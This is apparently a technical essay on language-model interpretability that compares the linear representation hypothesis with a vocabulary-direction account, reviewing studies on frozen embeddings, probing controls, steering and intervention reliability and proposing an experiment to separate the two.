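The vectors vary by degree, which gives this view some support. When Feng and Steinhardt moved two binding vectors close together, LLaMA-13B confused the pairs, but points between and beyond the original vectors often worked as new marks. In a program, by contrast, one variable can't be slightly different from another. Axes of meaning also overlap in token embeddings, so moving a word along one axis moves it along others.

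Yang and colleagues conclude that Llama probably carries out an approximate form of symbol processing. They point out that people's reasoning also depends on what a problem is about, even when its logical form stays the same. If symbol processing required perfect abstraction, human thought might not count as symbolic either. This seems a reasonable reply to the objection about traces of tokens, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the variables are fully discrete.

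A direction can meet the identity requirement if the model uses it in the same way across contexts. Binding vectors partly meet it, since they transfer well to some tasks and poorly to others. But a direction alone isn't discrete, because an activation can lie along it to any degree. Non-linear layers can push activations towards one of a few states, as they seem to do with weekdays, and the choice of an output token is fully discrete.

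Structured combination relies on the rest of the model more than the other symbol-like properties do. Adding directions produces something like a set, which doesn't record each item's role, so the model also needs separate positions, attention that follows marks or pointers, or a way to combine each item with its role. All of these can use linear features, so binding items to roles is compatible with the weak LRH. Binding fits the vocabulary-direction account less well, because the marks for "first pair" and the variables A and B stay useful when the words change and don't need to correspond to words themselves.

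## Which tests can tell the two accounts apart?

Many successful probes and steering vectors fit both accounts, because a direction inside the model can also lie close to an axis between token vectors. The accounts make different predictions in these four cases:

| Case | Vocabulary-direction account | Linear representation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings stripped of meaning | The input has no semantic axes, so a model that depends on them should do badly | The layers can build semantic directions anyway |
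| A word with two senses | An axis between other words' vectors separates the senses at inner layers | Some direction separates them, perhaps far from any such axis |
| A concept that no single token names | No direction, or only a mixture of token directions | A direction like any other |
| A direction moved between layers | It keeps its meaning | It may lose its meaning unless we translate it for the new layer |

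The middle column follows from the axis and constancy claims. The identity claim is compatible with every result in the table.

OthelloGPT already provides some evidence about concepts without a token. It has usable directions for "mine" and "yours", although every token in its vocabulary is a move. This favours the LRH, at least in its weak form.

To test a direction at two layers, suppose w is a probe that reads at layer 20 whether a review is favourable. If the feature has one direction throughout the network, w should also work at layer 10. If it doesn't, we can fit a linear map between the layers,

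h₂₀ ≈ Mh₁₀ + b

using text that has nothing to do with reviews, so that the map can't simply learn the feature. Since w · (Mh₁₀) = (Mᵀw) · h₁₀, the translated probe for layer 10 is Mᵀw. If w fails there and Mᵀw works, the feature has a direction at both layers, but not the same one. A steering vector v goes the other way, from layer 10 to layer 20, and becomes Mv.

This kind of translation also works between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used neutral text to fit maps between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the target model's above-chance performance. Steering vectors usually kept less of their effect, although most individual comparisons were inconclusive by the study's criteria.

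### A word with two senses

The token "bank" has the same embedding in "she robbed the bank" and "she fished from the bank", so before the first layer, projecting it onto any direction gives the same value in both sentences, apart from any position information. The layers have to add the information that distinguishes the two senses, and the accounts disagree about which direction they add it in.

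Suppose we use the token vectors of words like "cash" and "shore" to build a money–river axis, (1, −1, 0). Suppose also that the embedding of "bank" is (2, 1, 0), which is slightly on the money side.

| | Robbed the bank | Fished from the bank | Readings on the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 1, 0) | 1 and 1 |
| Layers add along the axis | (3, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 0) | 3 and −3 |
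| Layers add along another direction | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 1, −3) | 1 and 1 |

If the layers add along the axis, both accounts are right about "bank". In the last row, the axis can't distinguish the senses, but a probe with weights (0, 0, 1) gives 3 and −3. That result would fit the LRH and refute the constancy claim for this axis. A real model might add partly along the axis and partly in another direction.

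A good reading on the axis wouldn't be enough to support the constancy claim, because attention can copy information about "fished" or "river" into the vector at "bank". The axis might then reflect the topic of the sentence instead of the sense of the word. We could check this with sentences whose topic suggests the wrong sense, such as "the river flooded the bank's vault" and "he counted his cash on the grassy bank". We could then swap the readings between two sentences and ask the model whether a person could open an account at the bank.

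"Bank" also has more than two senses, since aircraft bank when they turn. An axis with two ends has no obvious place for a third sense, so the model would need at least one more direction.

### Embeddings without meaning

Grindrod and Grindrod concluded from RoBERTa's clusters that language models need a store of word meanings. Training a model whose embeddings can't hold meaning is one way to test whether that store has to be in the embeddings.

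In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov (2025) rendered each token's characters as a bitmap, resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, and used principal component analysis to turn the pixels into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. These embeddings stayed fixed during training, and they cluster by token length rather than by meaning. The models had 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters and were trained on about 9 billion tokens. The baselines had the same architecture but ordinary trainable embeddings.

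The paper's main result is on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. A model with frozen embeddings and 0.5 billion parameters scored 22.3%, and its counterpart with trainable embeddings scored 11.4%. Bochkov suggests that frozen embeddings help with reasoning because trainable embeddings have to learn both spelling and meaning in the same space.

However, guessing or always answering "A" would score about 25%, so neither score is evidence of knowledge or reasoning, and ignorance alone can't explain a score as low as 11.4%. Perhaps the trainable model often failed to give a valid answer. Frozen models that used Mistral Nemo's vocabulary also scored below 25%, getting between 4% and 16% on the subjects Bochkov plots. Some other frozen models beat 25% on those subjects, but the plot includes only subjects on which at least one model scored above 27%.

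The training curves are more useful. The frozen and trainable models learned at nearly the same rate. A model whose embeddings came from random black-and-white pixels also learned, but took 5 to 10 times as long. This may be because random pixels lose the spelling information in pictures of characters, where "boat" and "boats" look alike.

#### Sixteen binary digits

*Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?* (Bochkov, 2026) reports a much stronger test. The input for each of 49,152 tokens is the token's row number written as 16 binary digits, repeated 128 times to fill 2,048 dimensions. Two tokens' inputs are close if their row numbers match in most of their binary digits, whatever the tokens mean.

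Bochkov trained one model with a learned table and four with variants of the fixed code. All five had 1.7 to 1.8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion predictions.

| Benchmark | Guessing | Learned table | Fixed codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 25% | 57.8% | 51.4–53.3% |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 50% | 72.7% | 70.5–71.5% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | about 0% | 47.7% | 42.3–44.5% |
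| MMLU | 25% | 25.3% | 24.7–26.1% |

The fixed-code models did far better than guessing on every benchmark except MMLU, where the learned table didn't help either. They trailed the learned model by about 1 to 6 percentage points on the other three. Bochkov trained each version only once, so some of the gap could be chance. *Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* (Bochkov, 2026) reports an earlier comparison of models with about 0.5 billion parameters. Three runs with fixed codes had an average perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 2.36, against 2.44 with learned tables. Runs of the same version differed by nearly 5%, so this difference is too small to show that either version is better.

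Token numbers may not be completely arbitrary, because many tokenisers number common tokens first. But one of the four variants scrambled the digits, changing which tokens were close together, and scored almost as well as the others.

So a language model can learn a lot without semantic axes in its input embeddings, because its layers can make up for most of the loss. It still seems to do somewhat better when it can learn those axes. A defender of the vocabulary-direction account could treat the first layer's outputs as the real token vectors, but would then give up most of what distinguishes the account from the LRH. Those outputs are activations, and attention has already mixed context into them.

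All these models kept a trainable output matrix, so their unembedding vectors could still have semantic axes. Bochkov measured the models' performance but not which directions form inside them. The LRH predicts that a probe for, say, kind and cruel should work on the inner activations of a fixed-code model. Testing this would take little work, because Bochkov has released several of the models.

#### Trained embeddings and random layers

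Zhong and Andreas (2024) ran the opposite experiment in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*. They left the layers of small transformers at their random starting values and trained only the input embeddings, including the position embeddings, and the output matrix.

With two layers and 1,024 dimensions, these models reached a median accuracy of 100% on four tasks: addition modulo 199, ten-digit addition, looking up a value in a list, and checking whether parentheses balance. With only 16 dimensions, accuracy fell below 27% on every task except checking parentheses.

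The models did much worse when they had to store many facts. On a table of random associations, a random transformer with 128 dimensions memorised 4.5% of the entries, while a fully trained one memorised 80.5%. The fully trained model had about 2.5 times as many trainable parameters, but it also stored seven times as much information per parameter. On simple children's stories, the best random transformer had a loss of 2.64, equivalent to choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens. Full training reduced the loss to 1.35, or about 4 tokens. The random transformer's stories were mostly grammatical but made little sense.

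For modular addition, the trained embeddings formed a circle, as they do in fully trained networks. The layers were random and never trained, so they can't have learned to use this circle. Training must have shaped the embeddings to suit what the layers already computed. A regular pattern in the embeddings is therefore not evidence that the layers have learned anything about it.

A transformer can apparently store much of what it learns in either its embeddings or its layers when training changes only one of them. For language, leaving the layers untrained seems to hurt performance far more than leaving the embeddings untrained, although Zhong and Andreas's models were much smaller than Bochkov's. Ordinary training changes both, so neither experiment can show where an ordinary model stores a particular meaning.

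### Controls for a direction

A direction can pass a test for reasons unrelated to the concept. For example, a probe may memorise the label of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this in ELMo, an older recurrent language model. They gave every word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict these labels only by identifying the word and remembering its label.

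A linear probe predicted the real parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and the random ones with 71.2%. A non-linear probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The control can also change how we compare layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second on the real task, but the gap between the real and random tasks was larger in the second. The first layer may have done better only because it makes words easier to identify.

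*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this control gives a word like "love" the same label whether it is a noun or a verb. For the same reason, the control doesn't suit a probe for the senses of "bank". For that probe, we could label whole sentences at random, train on some and test on the rest. A score well above 50% would reveal a fault in the experiment, such as near-copies of a sentence in both sets. Testing on the training sentences would be useless because the probe could fit even random labels there.

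#### New wording

Testing a direction on held-out contexts shows whether it depends on how the researcher phrased the prompts. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, looked for directions that represent whether a model is being tested. Noël wrote six framings that present a prompt as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, then put identical tasks inside them. Pairing each test framing with each ordinary-use framing gave 36 directions, each calculated as the difference between the average activations for the two framings.

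When Noël built two directions from the same framings but different tasks, their cosine was 0.9995. With different framings, it was only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. That is still much higher than we would expect from unrelated vectors, so the directions share something. But a researcher who split only the tasks in half, and used the same framings in both halves, would conclude that the direction was almost perfectly reliable. The same caution applies to topics, and *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) keeps each topic in one half of the data when it compares directions for sentiment.

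#### Random directions and shuffled words

Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction can change a model's answers, so steering experiments need random vectors of equal length for comparison. Random directions are a useful comparison for probes too. Noël found that a direction with no information about evaluation could reproduce much of the published scores, because the two groups of test prompts differed so much in surface form.

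In a high-dimensional space, however, a random vector may lie mostly along directions in which the activations hardly vary. It could then have little effect and be too weak a baseline. A direction built from the same texts with shuffled labels is probably a fairer comparison.

The matching control for axes between token vectors is to shuffle the vectors among the words, as Park and colleagues did for categories such as "animal". This catches patterns that come from averaging or from the word lists. Lee and colleagues describe a study by Guo and others in which embeddings fitted attributes such as gender, age and occupation better before shuffling than after. Lee and colleagues warn that such a test can only reject one model of randomness. It can't establish that the attributes are linear.

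#### Another training run

A direction may also be an accident of one training run. Retraining from another random seed can reveal this, but two runs generally use unrelated coordinates. Researchers therefore have to compare cosines computed within each model or fit a map between the two models' embedding spaces, as they do for models of different sizes.

Another approach is to fit one dictionary to several models. *SharedSAE* (2026) did this with four language models and found that 88 of 90 latents were assigned the same concept in all four. The researchers had screened these latents first, partly to exclude those tied to a single token, so agreement may be lower across the whole dictionary.

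### Changing the activation

A direction could pass all these controls even if the model never uses it. To find out, researchers change the activation by adding to it, ablating part of it, or swapping in a value from another input. Suppose the direction v is (1, 0), the activation h is (3, 4), and the activation h′ for another input is (−2, 5):

| Test | Formula | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| Add | h + 5v | (8, 4) |
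| Ablate | h − (h · v)v | (0, 4) |
| Swap | h + (h′ · v − h · v)v | (−2, 4) |

Adding a direction's vector to an activation can easily push the activation outside its normal range. Ablation sets the reading along the direction to zero, which isn't necessarily neutral. If normal readings run from 10 to 20, zero is an extreme value. Ablation may also have no effect if the model has another source for the same information, as GPT-J did for first letters.

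A swap uses a reading that really occurs, although it may not occur together with the rest of the activation. It also tests a more specific prediction, that the model should give the answer that suits the other input and not just a different answer. A successful swap is therefore the best evidence of the three.

All three tests need a check for side effects. Sadeghi and Becker measured how much each intervention changed the next-token probabilities on neutral sentences, then compared directions at strengths that gave the same average change. Otherwise a direction could look better just because it disturbs the model more. Even with this check, an intervention might disrupt the task more than it disrupts neutral text.

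For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for probing was not the best for steering in any of the three models. One reason is that the best direction for probing depends on the noise in the activations. Under standard assumptions, it is Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class.

Suppose the averages of the two classes differ by Δ = (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The best probe is then (0.25, 1), which gives less weight to the noisier coordinate. But to move an activation from one class average to the other, we have to add (1, 1).

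Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions between these two extremes,

(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the best probe, and a large λ gives the direction of Δ. Steering consistently worked best closer to Δ than probing did. If we add a probe's weights to an activation and nothing happens, the model may still use the feature. We may have added the wrong vector.

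### How reliable are the interventions?

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured whether interventions change what they are meant to change. They used BERT, an older transformer that fills in missing words, and sentences like "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where the missing verb has to agree with "boy", not "keys".

The researchers tried to change BERT's representation of whether the subject is singular or plural without affecting its representation of the other noun. They then used separately trained probes to check the result. Completeness (C) measures how fully the intended property changed, and selectivity (S) measures how well the other property stayed the same. Both run from 0 to 1. Reliability is their harmonic mean,

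R = 2CS / (C + S)

which is low if either is low. The results for four of the six methods at the last layer were:

| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear, switches the value) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (non-linear, switches the value) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (linear, removes the property) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear, removes the property) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

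AlterRep and INLP used the same linear classifiers, so the large difference between them must come from switching the value instead of removing it. Part of the difference may be a measurement problem. After a perfect removal, the probe used to check the result should give singular and plural equal probability, but it was never trained on an activation for a noun that is neither. Canby and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the idea of removing such a property may be flawed. Either way, an experiment that relies only on ablation is hard to interpret.

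The best method also depended on the layer. Non-linear methods were more reliable in the first nine of BERT's 12 layers, and AlterRep was more reliable in the last three. In the studies that Lee and colleagues survey, by contrast, linear methods often worked best in the middle layers. The choice of feature may explain part of the difference, because the subject's number directly determines the form of the missing verb, which BERT has to predict from its last layer.

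The evidence for the earlier layers is also weaker. Canby and colleagues checked BERT's choice of verb only after interventions at the last layer, where AlterRep made it choose the wrong form almost every time. The ranking at earlier layers depends entirely on the checking probes, and a non-linear method could change these probes' predictions without changing anything that BERT uses. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same three measures to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so the measures aren't limited to BERT.

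### One concept measured in four ways

The most direct comparison of the two accounts would use several methods to find the same concept in one model. The closest study is *MAxBench* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), which compared ten methods on six concepts, such as animals and days, in four models. It sampled points from each method's representation of a concept, moved the model's activations towards them, and checked whether the text stayed on the concept and covered its full range. Subspaces centred on the average activation for the concept worked better than single directions, mainly because of where they were centred. But none of the ten methods uses axes between token vectors or J-lens vectors, so the benchmark can't compare the two accounts.

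An experiment that could do so might look for favourable–unfavourable in Llama-3.1-8B, which has a single residual stream. Its input and output matrices are also separate, so an effect of the input vectors couldn't simply come from using the same vectors at the output. At several layers, researchers would find four directions:

| Direction | Source | Natural use |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding axis | Input vectors of ten pairs such as "good" and "bad" | Adding |
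| Probe | Labelled restaurant reviews | Reading |
| SAE latent | The latent that best separates the same reviews | Reading with the encoder, adding with the decoder |
| J-lens vector | Differences between J-lens vectors for the same ten pairs | Reading |

A fair comparison needs a reading vector and an adding vector for every method. Sadeghi and Becker describe a standard way to convert a reading vector into an adding vector, which is to multiply it by the covariance matrix of the activations. In the example with noise, this multiplication turns the probe (0.25, 1) back into a multiple of (1, 1). Multiplying by the inverse of the matrix converts an adding vector into a reading vector, although with limited data the inverse needs a correction like the λ above.

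#### Why cosines are not enough

Measuring the angles between the four directions would be informative if they agreed closely. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.85 between a mean difference and a trained probe, although the first comes from a simple formula and the second from an optimisation that could have found a different direction.

Low cosines are harder to interpret. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) used three methods to find a direction that indicates which of two conflicting instructions a model follows. All three separated the outcomes well, with peak accuracies of 81% to 97%, but the average cosines between their directions were only 0.02 to 0.30. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) found that nearly orthogonal steering vectors can also have similar effects. The experiment should therefore compare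 the directions' effects.

#### The test

The test passages should differ in kind from the restaurant reviews, such as letters about a landlord, and should contain none of the words in the ten pairs. The questions should be about things like how many stars the writer would give, or whether the writer would renew the lease. If the answer could be "good" or "bad", an intervention might work just by making one of those words more likely.

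Researchers would swap the activation's component along each direction between a favourable and an unfavourable passage and check whether the model's answers changed to match. They would choose the layers, the sparse autoencoder (SAE) latent and the strength on half of the passages and report results on the other half. They would also match all the directions, including controls built from shuffled labels, by their side effect on neutral text. Swapping the entire activation would show the largest effect possible at that position. If that swap did nothing, the model must be using information stored elsewhere.

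Two directions may have the same effect only because they overlap. To check this, let e be the adding vector for the embedding axis, and let p and w be the probe's adding and reading vectors. The vector

e′ = e − [(w · e) / (w · p)] p

has no effect on the probe's reading, because w · e′ = 0. If e changes the answers but e′ doesn't, the embedding axis probably works through the probe's direction. The researchers would then do the same in reverse, and for every other pair of methods. Anthropic's researchers did something similar when they held a concept's J-lens readings fixed and changed the rest of the activation.

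| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| All four work at every layer and stop working when another's reading is fixed | The concept has essentially one direction throughout, as the constancy claim requires, and the weak LRH holds too |
| The embedding axis works only in early layers, and the other three share an effect in the middle | The constancy claim fails, the weak LRH holds, and the middle direction is still tied to words through the later layers |
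| Only the probe and the SAE latent work in the middle | The weak LRH holds for a direction that the vocabulary doesn't reveal |
| The probe reads accurately, but only swapping a larger subspace works | The model uses the information, but the strong LRH probably fails for this concept |
| The probe reads accurately, but no swap works | The information is present, with no evidence that the model uses it at that position |

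The second outcome seems most likely, given how much the J-lens vectors in Claude differ from the unembedding vectors until late in the network. Any of these results would apply to only one concept in one model, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment with the senses of "bank" and with a concept that has no token. They would also have to check the result in a smaller model that they can train from several seeds.

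One of Bochkov's fixed-code models would make a good negative control. Its favourable–unfavourable embedding axis would be built from the binary digits of token numbers, so it shouldn't carry meaning. If swapping along that axis still changed the answers in the right way, the experiment would be flawed.
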